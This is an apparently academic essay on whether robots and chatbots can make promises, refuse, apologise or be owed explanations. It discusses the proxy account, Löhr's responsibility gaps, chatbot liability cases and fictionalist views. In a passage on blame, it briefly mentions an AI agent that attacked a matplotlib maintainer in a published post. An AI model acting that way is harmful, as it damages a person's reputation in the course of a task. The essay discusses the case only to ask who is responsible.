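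A robot capable of uptake would be safer here than one that only responded to feedback, because it could notice that it had knowingly polluted the water and that people were blaming it too little. People sometimes do this when they refuse an excuse that somebody else has made for them. But such a robot would have to hold itself to a standard that its partners weren't enforcing, and neither the threat of blame nor a partner's refusal to cooperate would give it any reason to.

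Stuart and Kneer don't claim to know why the effect occurs. They favour the explanation that when people have suffered, participants look past the robot for a responsible human, so that responsibility doesn't disappear. When nobody has suffered, participants have less need to look for one, and they blame the robot about as freely as they would blame a person.

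## Whether the duties belong to the robot or to its owner

If a parking machine takes your coins and prints no ticket, you may get angry at the machine, but the parking company owes you the money. Some philosophers hold a similar view of machines that talk, called the proxy account, on which a machine's promises, assertions and apologies are really those of the people or company behind it. If so, the robot Anita might be able to refuse, argue and take criticism and still owe Arnold nothing, because the duties would belong to whoever she was acting for.

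### Speaking for somebody else

Nickel (2013) gives an early version of the account in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. He thought that programs that compose things like route directions partly author what they produce, since perhaps no human had ever considered the directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk before a computer wrote them. But he thought it absurd to hold a computer to account for a promise or an assertion. So he divided the speaker's role. The machine supplies the words, and the person or company that deploys it gives them their force as a promise or a statement and answers for them.

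Nickel compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. Lisa has to deal with the shop and choose a brand, but Bart has to answer if somebody asks why she bought wholewheat. The account also works well for machines that mislead people. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the designers of a car's navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. An apology from the navigation system would satisfy few drivers.

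A proxy can't commit its principal to just anything. Green and Michel (2022) argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* that a machine can speak for its principal as long as it stays within the principal's commitments. They imagine a German municipality where police robots stop speeding drivers, ask about the circumstances, and give a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. A robot that fines a driver does so on behalf of the police. If it demanded the driver's watch, it presumably wouldn't be acting on their behalf.

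Löhr also counts René van Woudenberg and colleagues (2024) among the account's defenders, along with Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who deny that anything can be good or bad for a chatbot. But in the passage he quotes, van Woudenberg and colleagues say only that ChatGPT can't make assertions because it can't take responsibility for what it says. That leaves open the possibility that nobody has asserted anything. Nickel allows for this too, since he thinks it's possible that nobody is responsible for artificial speech.

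A proxy theorist would translate talk about what Anita and her partners owe each other roughly like this:

- "Anita owes Arnold an apology for the soup" means that the company behind her owes him one.
- "Arnold owes Anita an explanation for leaving her on the mountain" means that he owes it to whoever lent her to him.
- "Anita was entitled not to be pushed" means that John owed it to her owner not to damage her.

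Apologies look like the hardest case for this approach, because a sincere apology seems to need regret or remorse. Green and Michel therefore doubt that a machine without feelings can apologise sincerely. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot with the beliefs needed to make assertions might lack the agency and social standing to apologise. But a hotel receptionist can apologise for last night's noise on the hotel's behalf without feeling remorse, even if she wasn't there, provided the hotel has authorised her to apologise and intends to do something about the noise. So a robot, like a letter, could presumably deliver a company's apology.

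The translations work less well when the robot's owner is the person dealing with it. If Arnold has bought Anita and lives alone, a duty to her owner would be a duty to himself. A proxy theorist can accept that he then owes nobody anything, as most of us would say of a man who kicks his own lawnmower. It is harder for the theorist to explain what Anita says to him. When she tells him that dinner will be ready at seven, she isn't speaking for the manufacturer, which has no view about his dinner. The only other person she could be speaking for is Arnold, but he isn't telling himself when dinner will be ready. The proxy account was designed for machines that deal with customers on a company's behalf, whereas Anita mostly works for the person she is talking to.

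### Two answers about the soup

Löhr argued in 2022 that what Anita owes Arnold can't be reduced to what the company owes him, because each would give him a different kind of reason for the same mistake. Anita would defend the salt, excuse it or apologise. The company would say her algorithm still had things to learn, and would probably refer him to an engineer who could explain how it worked. Löhr compares this to asking a neuroscientist why a boy, Timmy, spilled the milk. The scientist might describe a mechanism in Timmy's brain, whereas Timmy would say "I forgot".

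But the company is more like Timmy's parents than like the neuroscientist, who had no part in bringing him up. If the milk spilled on a neighbour's rug, she might ask his parents about it, and they might say that they shouldn't have given him such a full glass. Their answer is about what they did, rather than about a mechanism or Timmy's own reason. Arnold can likewise ask the company about what it did, such as why it sold a cooking robot that hadn't learned how much salt people can stand.

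A machine can also have its own reason for doing something without owing anyone a justification. Suppose a chess program gives up a bishop to win a rook three moves later. Its programmer may play too poorly to have thought of this, so we have to look to the program for the reason. Yet the program doesn't owe its opponent a justification. Similarly, the soup example shows where Arnold should look for the reason for the salt, but it doesn't settle who has to answer to him for it.

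### Socks, chocolate and a cold oven

Löhr's later argument is about responsibility rather than reasons. It builds on Andreas Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap, introduced in 2004. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office block. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or controlled what the lift would do after that learning, so it seems wrong to blame the manufacturer, and it isn't clear who else is to blame.

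In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning after you buy it. He accepts the proxy account for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. He also thinks Amazon would be responsible for any racist remarks Alexa made. But suppose you tell Alexa to turn the oven on at six, and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. According to the manual, you shouldn't expect Alexa to get everything right, and it might need a year or so to adapt to you. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for your cold dinner. It would become responsible only if the mistakes continued after Alexa should have learned to avoid them, because the product would then be defective.

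The argument against the proxy account goes roughly like this:

1. By saying "OK, sure!" and then not turning the oven on, Alexa seems to have failed in something it owed you.
2. Amazon couldn't have controlled or predicted this failure, and the product isn't defective, so Amazon hasn't failed in anything it owed you.
3. So what Alexa seems to owe you is not simply something that Amazon owes you.

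The second step is doubtful. Amazon couldn't have predicted this cold dinner, but it predicts in its manual that there will be some. If 100,000 households used the oven once a day and Alexa got it wrong one time in fifty, Amazon could expect about 2,000 cold dinners a day. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down either, but it pays for the ones that do because it agreed to. Whether Amazon has to answer for the dinners depends on what it agreed to do when it sold the product, as well as on what it could foresee or control.

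Löhr's manual says that you can return Alexa after a year, no questions asked, so it might be a promise by the company to answer for Alexa's mistakes. Or it might be a warning that leaves the risk with you. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of software agents. It treats the agent as a proxy for its designer's intent, but holds that a user who agrees to the terms becomes responsible for using it safely, while the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. On either reading of the manual, a person or a company is responsible for the cold dinner. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. If they can, Amazon could close much of the responsibility gap by announcing that it will answer for whatever Alexa gets wrong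 in its first year.

If you had invited five friends to dinner, they would hold you responsible, not Alexa or Amazon, because you left their lasagne to a machine that was still learning and they never agreed to the manual.

Löhr could fairly object that paying for a dinner is different from answering for a broken promise. An insurer that pays for a fire hasn't wronged anyone, and Amazon might refund the food without answering your complaint that "you said you'd do it". Löhr thinks this complaint is directed. Some philosophers say that what happened with the lift was just an accident for which nobody is responsible, but he thinks we can't say the same about Alexa once we describe it as making promises.

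Even if no human is a fitting target for the complaint, it doesn't follow that the machine is one. If a tree falls on your car in a storm and nobody was negligent, the tree isn't to blame. Löhr partly accepts this. He calls the situation a gap because the chatbot doesn't seem capable of being accountable either. He says we must either deny that such machines speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. In the 2022 paper, he moved more quickly from the claim that the company wasn't responsible for the soup to the claim that the mistake was Anita's.

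I also think that calling the cold dinner an accident is more plausible than he allows. If the timer on an ordinary oven had jammed, we would call it bad luck. A timer with a recorded voice that said "OK, sure!" would owe us no more than one that clicked. Alexa may be very different from a talking timer, but Amazon's lack of responsibility can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both cases.

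### What parents and employers answer for

Two parties often answer for the same mistake. If Timmy kicks a ball through the neighbour's window, his parents may owe her a new window while Timmy owes her an apology. They may also apologise for letting him play there, but that doesn't replace his apology. When a shop assistant insults a customer, the shop may refund her, and she may still want the assistant to say sorry.

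Amazon could owe you a refund while Alexa owes you something else, so Löhr doesn't need to show that Amazon isn't responsible for the oven, and a proxy theorist can't refute him just by pointing out that the company pays. Green and Michel's view allows for this. Löhr quotes them as holding that the designers bear the ultimate responsibility for what a machine says, but in that passage they are summarising Nickel. They themselves conclude that we might trace the moral evaluation of a machine's speech back to its designers, include the machine among the agents we assess morally, or do both.

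Something that acts under supervision doesn't always share responsibility for what it does. If your dog knocks over the neighbour's bins, you clear up and apologise, and there is nothing left for the dog to do. Parents answer for a toddler in much the same way, though children gradually take on some of the responsibility themselves. In Nickel's example, Bart answers for the flour so long as Lisa did her job adequately. If she spent the money on sweets, Bart may have to explain why he trusted her with it, but Lisa will also have to answer for spending it.

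The soup and the oven are failures too, so they are like the sweets rather than the flour. Whether a robot has its own share of responsibility then depends on what it can do when asked about the failure. Anita, who can tell fair criticism from unfair and explain why she added the salt, is at least somewhat like Lisa. An assistant that can only keep adjusting until the dinners come out warm is more like the dog. What Amazon does and doesn't answer for is the same with both machines, so we can't use it to tell which kind we are dealing with.

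### Companies that disown what their chatbots say

Nickel saw that a company could use a proxy to obscure who is responsible. He imagined a program that sells airline tickets without accounting for a recent price rise. The company might claim that the agreements didn't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. It would be arguing, in effect, that nobody was responsible for what the program said.

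About a decade later, Air Canada tried something similar. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't allow this, as another page of the website made clear, and refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

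The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. He thought the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate. His reasoning fits the proxy account in that it treats the false statement as the airline's own. But the airline lost because it had been careless, and a company might also be careless about a machine that doesn't speak for it.

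In another case, an operator said that its chatbot worked largely autonomously. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's note on the case, the court accepted only that this might show that the operator didn't directly control individual answers. The court thought the operator still had enough influence because it could instruct the chatbot through a prompt and filter its replies by keyword. This weakens the second step of Löhr's argument, at least as a guide to the law, because a company that can't control a particular answer may still control the conditions in which its machine produces answers. MME (2026), another law firm, warns businesses that false statements by their chatbots about products, prices or delivery can lead to contractual obligations, damages or fines.

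Companies don't always lose, though. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a libel case in Georgia in which OpenAI argued that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's statements. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist had soon found out that the claim was false. So a warning to expect errors, like the one in Alexa's manual, can help a company in court.

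*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* also points out that, because the law doesn't treat a chatbot as a speaker, either the user or the company has to answer for harm that its words cause. Each has a reason to blame the other. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her teenage son's death, the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. If the robot could also be held responsible, both the user and the company could blame it, and it would have no money to pay damages.

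### Whether blaming the robot shields the company

More than one person can be fully to blame for the same harm, as two drivers can be if they collide while both are looking at their phones. Löhr's view would not have helped Air Canada, since a wrong fare is much more like socks instead of chocolate than like a cold oven. He holds the owner responsible for property that a robot breaks, and he excuses nobody merely because a machine was involved.

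Löhr's oven example could still give companies an excuse. If a company can excuse a year of mistakes by calling them learning in the manual, it might be tempted to extend that to five years. Löhr's technicians can't force Alexa to learn what you need it to, but Amazon could stop it from controlling ovens until it was more reliable, or have it ask you to confirm the time. "It's still learning" explains the cold dinner, but somebody also decided that the product was ready to sell.

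People seem reluctant to let machines take the blame. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users respond to chatbots' apologies, participants also explained how much control and responsibility they thought chatbots had. About 31% emphasised that humans make and control AI, or that users have to check what it produces. About 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness that can't truly understand or be morally responsible. This fits Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that when somebody has suffered, people look beyond the robot for a responsible human. But participants were describing chatbots in general, and people may answer differently when a particular chatbot has just cost them money.

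I suspect a robot would more often shield its company by apologising well. If Alexa apologises for the cold dinner and promises to do better, you may never write to Amazon, and Amazon may never learn how many dinners went cold, or may find it easy not to ask. A human receptionist who spends all day apologising for her employer will eventually complain to him about it. A robot could pass complaints on too, but only if the company wanted to receive them.

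Sometimes blame is hard to assign because too many people might be responsible. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, discusses the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a post. It says the people responsible might include those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who designed the setting in which it published the post. Löhr would rightly say that the operator's anonymity doesn't create a real responsibility gap, since somebody may be responsible even if we can't find them. The agent's apology didn't reduce what its operator owed Shambaugh.

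Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, describe two dangers that any solution has to avoid. AI might prevent us from holding humans responsible, or it might lead us to blame people unfairly for things they couldn't control. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they also argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when we can treat their outputs as reasons for belief. This suggests a fair rule for companies. An airline, for example, should either stand behind its chatbot's answers about fares or say clearly that customers can't rely on them.

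New laws could help with this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* proposes that the European Union define conversational liability for chatbots, including a duty of care that reflects how vulnerable the user is. Löhr thinks that a law that fills a responsibility gap confirms that the gap existed. This may be true of who pays, which a legislature can decide as it likes. But a law that made Amazon pay for a dinner Alexa failed to cook wouldn't establish whether Alexa had promised to cook it.

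## Whether the language is metaphor, pretence or literal

Arnold tells his sister how he left the robot Anita on the mountain, and she says that Anita was entitled to an explanation. She knows perfectly well that Anita is a robot, so she could mean any of these things:

- *Metaphor.* She is talking about the robot as if it were a person to get something else across, perhaps that hikes go badly when nobody tells Anita the plan.
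- *Pretence.* She is playing along with a game in which Anita is a hiking companion, and in the game it is true that Arnold owes Anita an explanation.
- *Literal truth in the existing sense.* "Entitled" means what it has always meant, and it turns out to be true of Anita, just as "clock" was true of the first clock that ran on quartz.
- *Literal truth in a widened sense.* The word has stretched to cover robots. "Sailing" once meant travelling by the force of the wind, and then people began to say that steamships sailed.

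She might also mean the word literally and be mistaken, like people who warn each other about the evil eye. Löhr claimed in 2022 that people who talk like this about cooperobs are right and use the words in their existing sense.

### Testing for metaphor

Four questions help show whether a remark is a metaphor. Can the speaker put it in plainer words without losing anything? Do further duties follow from it? Does she take it back when pressed? Does the thing she is talking about answer?

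"The car refuses to start" looks like a metaphor on all four counts. "The car won't start" means the same thing, and nobody owes the car anything as a result. If a passenger asks what the car objects to, the driver will say it's only the battery, and the car itself doesn't speak.

"The company apologised" means more than that the chief executive read out a statement. The apology still commits the company after she has resigned, and customers can now expect the company to put things right. If somebody objects that a company can't apologise because it has no mouth, a journalist who reported the apology will point to the statement rather than withdraw the story. A customer who finds the apology inadequate can write to the company and get a reply, though a member of staff will write it.

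Whether "the robot refused" is literal depends on the robot. If Anita, a robot, has a flat battery, "refused" is a metaphor, as it is for a car that won't start. But suppose she won't carry planks up the scaffold because it is unsafe, and will carry them once Arnold shows her that it has been made safe. If Arnold tells the foreman only that the planks are still on the ground, the foreman may send for an electrician when he needs a scaffolder. If the foreman asks whether Arnold means that she has broken down, Arnold will say no, she refused. Anita can also tell the foreman why she refused. Few duties follow from her refusal, but that is true of most people's refusals too.

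These results count against the view that all such talk is merely metaphorical. But "refused" could be literally true of Anita even if "entitled" is not, and the tests are less helpful with "entitled". To say she is entitled to an explanation might just mean that she won't hike with Arnold again unless he explains himself, and that this is a sensible condition. This paraphrase covers most of what Löhr thinks such talk does. It leaves out the idea that Arnold wronged her, but a sceptic rejects that idea anyway. Asking whether further duties follow doesn't help either, because the dispute is about whether Arnold has any duty to Anita.

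The withdrawal test shows only what a speaker means, not whether the claim is true. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. As Miyahara and Shimizu recount in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, the model had produced statements saying it wanted Google to consider its well-being, and Lemoine thought the company should take them as seriously as an employee's request. He didn't back down when Google told him there was no evidence of sentience. He clearly meant his claim literally, but most experts thought he was wrong.

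Someone who favours the metaphorical reading can also say that an expression may be useful and hard to paraphrase and still be a metaphor. The philosopher Max Black argued in the 1950s that a plain paraphrase of a good metaphor loses some of the insight. Donald Davidson later argued that a metaphor has no second meaning for a paraphrase to capture, because it works by getting us to notice things. On either view, a good metaphor would fail the paraphrase test. Economists say that an economy is overheating, draw conclusions about what would cool it, and advise central banks accordingly. They would struggle to say the same thing as briefly in other words, but they don't mean that the economy literally has a temperature.

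This reply works well for paraphrase but less well against the fact that Anita answers back, since an overheating economy doesn't dispute the diagnosis. But a glove puppet can also answer back, and we don't conclude that it has opinions. Someone who denies that Anita is literally entitled to anything may therefore do better to say that Arnold's sister is pretending than that she is speaking metaphorically.

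### Chatbots as characters in a game

Philosophers call a view fictionalist if it treats some apparently factual way of talking as a kind of fiction or pretence. Drayson (2021) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that fictionalism is attractive because it lets people keep talking in that way without committing themselves to the existence of the things they seem to be talking about. Some philosophers are fictionalists about numbers, and others about moral facts.

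Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the puzzle that people plainly learn things from chatbots even though, on most theories of meaning, chatbot output is literally meaningless. Depending on the theory, meaning requires a speaker with intentions, a speaker who follows conventions, or the right causal or social links between words and the things they refer to. Mallory thought that existing chatbots met none of these requirements. People can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from a chatbot, for example, which they couldn't do if they treated its words as mere marks.

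Mallory's solution draws on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. A prop is an object that helps determine what they should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, a chatbot's words can be a prop even if nobody meant anything by them. The user is supposed to imagine that a character has asked a question or made a claim.

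In make-believe, people usually care more about the story than the props, but sometimes they care more about the props. Somebody who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants you to imagine a boot so that you can find Crotone. Walton calls this prop-oriented make-believe, and Mallory thinks much of our use of chatbots is like this. In his view, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything, but the listener still learns from it when to be at the cinema.

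Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how easily a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory disagrees. If she had believed the machine was intelligent, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely caught up in a game of therapy, much as people cry at plays without believing that anyone has died, and didn't want her boss to watch.

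On this view, Arnold's sister may be neither deluded nor right. Anita's complaint prompts people to imagine a hiker whose companion has let her down, and "she was entitled to an explanation" is true of that hiker. Because the make-believe is prop-oriented, people also learn from it what it takes to get the real machine to cooperate. A fictionalist can therefore accept nearly everything Löhr says about how the words function and still deny that any robot is entitled to anything. Fictionalism is a more serious rival to Löhr's view than the claim that such talk is useless, because it explains the usefulness without assuming that a word's function determines its correct use.

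Mallory was writing about whether chatbots' words mean anything, not about what anybody owes them, and he limited his theory to chatbots that existed at the time. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, applies the idea to accountability. He argues that AI agents are held accountable for what they do only according to a useful fiction. He thinks the companies that develop and deploy them should make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual.

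Strong feelings don't show that a person has stopped pretending. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) defend a fictionalist account of how users engage emotionally with an artificial agent. Users pretend that the agent has a life of its own, and imagine what it does when they aren't looking. On this account, Arnold could feel guilty all the way down the mountain while still pretending.

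Fictionalism has more trouble explaining people who know they are dealing with a machine but still think it owes them something. According to Mallory, people either believe they are engaging with agents, which would be a mass delusion, or only make believe that they are. But someone might think that a robot is a new sort of partner, neither a person nor a mere thing, that people can let down in some ways but not in others. She may be wrong about this, but she knows the robot is a machine, and she isn't pretending.

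### Robots as depictions

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer have a similar theory about robots with bodies. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022), they ask how people can know that a robot is a mechanical artefact and still treat it as a receptionist or a tutor. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of a receptionist, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy as a depiction of a cheeky boy. Anyone who watches a dummy is dealing with three things at once: some painted wood, the wood seen as a depiction, and the boy it depicts. Likewise, a hotel guest can notice that the robot's arm has stuck while politely waiting for the receptionist it depicts to finish her sentence.

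Unlike someone looking at a portrait, a guest who tells the receptionist about his journey takes part in the scene as well as watching it. This makes the depiction theory a natural one for Anita. But if a ventriloquist's dummy insults a man in the front row, the man will complain to the ventriloquist, who supplied the words. When a learning robot produces an insult that nobody scripted, there is no equivalent person to complain to. A depiction theorist then needs something like the proxy account to say who has to answer for the remark, and that account had trouble with robots that work for the person they are talking to.

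Some critics of the theory that people see robots as depictions thought that people put robots in a category of their own. Others thought that people respond to robots largely automatically, without interpreting them as depictions. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, points out that interactive robots blur the distinction between the character and the prop. If an actor playing a butler drops a tray, we can usually tell whether the butler or the actor was clumsy, but if the robot Anita drops one, it is much harder to tell whether the character or the prop did it.

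Something can depict an activity while doing it. At a dinner theatre, an actor playing a waiter may really serve the audience their food, so a customer who gets the wrong dish has a real complaint. Clark and Fischer may therefore be right about how people see Anita even if she really refuses things. Their theory is about how people make sense of robots, and it leaves open whether a robot could also be what it depicts.

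### When the refusal costs something

Players can drop a pretence whenever they like. Children playing "the floor is lava" stay off the carpet until the phone rings, and then somebody walks across it to answer. Suppose Anita stops work on the house in November because Arnold keeps buying the wrong wood, and rain gets in through the half-finished roof and ruins the floor. The floor would still be ruined if Arnold said he wasn't playing any more.

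He may still have been playing, because fictions often have real consequences. A character in a computer game may refuse to sell you a sword until you have apologised to her brother, and you may spend a whole evening finding him. You really lose the evening, but you don't owe the brother anything. Mallory mentions customers who go along with the fiction of a helpful assistant to buy tickets online, and these customers spend real money and get real tickets.

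The cost means that Arnold has to deal with Anita whether or not he pretends. If he stops pretending, he needs another way to describe what she is doing. He might say that the machine stops when it detects the wrong wood and starts again when it detects the right kind. If that description is all he needs, talking about her refusing was just a convenient way to operate a machine.

But Arnold can argue with Anita. If he tells her that the cheaper wood is strong enough for an inside wall, and it meets the building regulations, she will go back to work. To persuade her this way, he has to find out whether the wood *is* strong enough, and that question isn't part of any pretence. He may even discover that she was right. A fictionalist can allow for this, because we can learn about the world from fiction. Still, pretence adds very little to an explanation of why Arnold checks Anita's reasons against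 the regulations and changes his order.

If Arnold apologises to Anita for the trouble once the wood is sorted out, the regulations don't settle whether he owed her an apology. So fictionalism is more plausible for apologies and entitlements than for refusals and reasons. Someone could consistently hold that Anita literally refused and literally had a good reason, but was entitled to an apology only within the pretence. The ruined floor doesn't count against this combination, because Arnold suffered the loss, not Anita.

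### Varieties of "as if"

Some things are partly real, falling between full reality and mere pretence. In *Towards an Ontology of Simulated Social Interaction* (2017), Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, argued against treating people's dealings with robots as fictional. She distinguished five ways a robot can simulate part of an interaction, which she called approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. The robot can also carry out that part in full.

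A robot can do different parts of a refusal in different ways. The parts might be taking in the request, weighing it, saying no, and not doing what was asked. If a robot can do each part in any of six ways, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, though most are of no practical interest. A toy that shakes its head every ten seconds displays only one part of a refusal. Anita fully does the last part, since the planks stay on the ground, even if she only imitates weighing the request. Asking whether her refusal as a whole is real or pretended ignores these differences between its parts.

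Seibt's approach also raises a problem for Löhr. According to Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), a notice for one of her lectures, what people do together depends on how they cooperate, even if their individual actions are functionally similar. For example, two friends carrying a piano upstairs may make the same movements as two prisoners carrying one under guard. A friend who walks off halfway lets the other down, but it is far from clear that a prisoner who does so breaks any agreement with his fellow prisoner. So Anita could do everything a human partner does and still not take part in the same kind of activity. Löhr would have to show that the activity is the same in the respects that create entitlements.

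### Asserting a little

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong cases both for and against the view that chatbots can assert things, and look for a middle position. Chatbots arguably have the function of informing people, and they defend, explain and retract what they say. They also seem to switch between asserting and other uses of words, which is why we complain if a chatbot makes up a fact but not if it makes up a story we asked for. On the other side, assertion may require understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of what other people think, and the right relation to the norms of assertion, and it is doubtful whether chatbots have any of these.

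Williams and Bayne reject fictionalism because it can't adequately account for the difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator. They think chatbots are closer than calculators to human speakers in substance as well as appearance. Mallory accepts that chatbots and calculators differ only in how convincing the characters are, as Pac-Man differs from the characters in later computer games.

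Williams and Bayne's alternative starts from a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. It isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may not quite understand the word, or know what her listener already knows. That doesn't mean she is pretending to speak, or speaking on her parents' behalf. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter because she has some features of a speaker who makes assertions, some of them only partly. They think advanced chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of features.

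They argue that the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots have the relevant features partially, rather than lacking them. For belief, they cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two language models, which found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity could make the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. This suggests that something like belief influenced what the models said, though it falls well short of showing that they had beliefs like ours.

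Green and Michel object to degrees of this kind. They think a promise or an assertion is either made or not, and that it makes little sense to say somebody has promised to some extent. Williams and Bayne reply, in effect, that the abilities behind speech develop bit by bit, so it would be odd if the capacity for assertion arrived all at once.

This seems right about abilities, but duties and entitlements need separate treatment. If a four-year-old promises to feed the fish and forgets, her parents may remind her or even scold her a little. They hold her to the promise, but less strictly than they would an adult. So a child's duties seem to grow with her abilities, but her entitlements don't seem to grow in the same way. If her father promises to take her to the zoo but goes to the pub instead, he has let her down, even though she is far too young to keep promises reliably herself.

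A robot that was only partly able to answer criticism might therefore have something like a child's duties. This would help Löhr with the oversalted soup, but less with Anita's complaint about the hike, because the girl's claim on her father doesn't depend on how well she can argue with him.

### Degenerate speech acts

Other philosophers think that talk of proto-assertion credits the machines with too much. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, proposes calling what chatbots produce "degenerate speech acts". These systematically simulate the commitments of an ordinary assertion, but nobody takes on those commitments. The chatbot gives reasons and withdraws its claims, as an asserter would, but on this view it isn't answerable for them.

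The argument relies on a distinction that Robert Brandom developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, between following a rule and merely behaving in line with it. A flock of sheep that happens to keep to the left on a country lane is behaving in line with the British rule of the road, but it would make no mistake by moving to the right. Sambrotta thinks language models are in a similar position. They have learned which words tend to follow which, and so respond to statistical norms. Sambrotta thinks these are the wrong kind of norm, and so rejects Williams and Bayne's view that the models are partway towards making assertions.

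The conclusion may be true of the models Sambrotta has in mind, but the same argument would show that people don't follow rules of inference either. A complete description of the cells in Arnold's brain would mention electrical and chemical regularities but no rules of inference, yet we don't conclude that Arnold merely behaves in line with those rules. A description of how a system works at one level can't by itself establish that the system isn't following rules at another.

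Sambrotta's own theory of meaning also makes it hard to permanently deny that robots can be speakers. On that theory, people become speakers by joining a practice in which others treat them as committed to what they say, challenge them, and expect them to adjust. Suppose people dealt with Anita in this way for years, and she accepted their fair challenges and rejected their unfair ones. It would then be unclear what she lacked, though one could still insist that she was only simulating. Sambrotta allows that future developments may narrow the gap between robots and human speakers.

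The word "simulation" can also mislead us about refusals. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a program that simulates a game of chess has played one. Refusing is more like chess. If Anita only simulates a refusal to carry the planks, Arnold still has to carry them himself. Apologising seems to fall in between, because a simulated apology may give the other person a promise to rely on without anyone regretting what happened.

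### Löhr's dilemma

By the time he wrote *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr no longer argued simply that the words apply. He presented a dilemma for cases in which no human has the commitments that a chatbot's words seem to bring with them. Either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility so that it covers them. Löhr prefers to broaden it. (In his conclusion he words the choice differently, as one between denying that the chatbot is accountable, which would make it less useful, and admitting that we have no idea what it is doing.)

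Löhr thinks it would be very awkward to say that chatbots don't speak, because we would then have no language for what they do. This seems exaggerated. We say that a thermometer reads twenty degrees and that a departure board shows a delay, without implying that either device has committed itself to anything. We could also describe what chatbots do as make-believe, proto-assertion or degenerate speech acts. Löhr could reply that these terms all borrow from the language of human speech, but a borrowed term can still be informative, as "horseless carriage" was when it told people fairly well what to expect.

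A note in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also suggests a solution. Löhr says speech acts normally have normative consequences, but an utterance might count as a promise without them. If so, a chatbot could speak without being responsible for what it says. It would be an abnormal speaker, but we would not need to broaden anything.

Broadening the notion of responsibility to include chatbots seems to concede that they weren't responsible in the old sense. But Löhr said in 2022 that within a joint action it makes sense to hold a robot responsible for what it does, and that people who applied normative words to cooperobs weren't misusing them. It is hard to see how those words could already be correct if they first need a new meaning.

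Löhr might say that the two papers are about different machines. The cooperobs in the 2022 paper can assess criticism and refuse to work with people. Alexa 2.0 apologises when the user corrects it and promises to be more careful, but in his examples it never rejects an unfair criticism or refuses a request. The old concept might therefore cover Anita but not Alexa. This would make the two papers consistent, but the dilemma would be less pressing, because we could say that Alexa isn't responsible for anything yet.

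Löhr might instead say that our theory of responsibility needs broadening, rather than the meaning of the word. People who thought every clock had to tick were wrong about clocks, and they could correct their theory without changing what "clock" meant. Perhaps philosophers who think only humans can be responsible are wrong in the same way. This reply fits the 2022 paper best. But Löhr calls the broadening a form of conceptual engineering, which usually means deliberately changing a concept or replacing it with a better one.

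Whichever he means, he needs to explain the broader notion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that theories of assertion are too centred on humans and that a more abstract theory would fit machines. Williams and Bayne make a similar objection to them, which is that somebody would have to produce that theory and show that it was better than the existing ones for reasons beyond its including chatbots.

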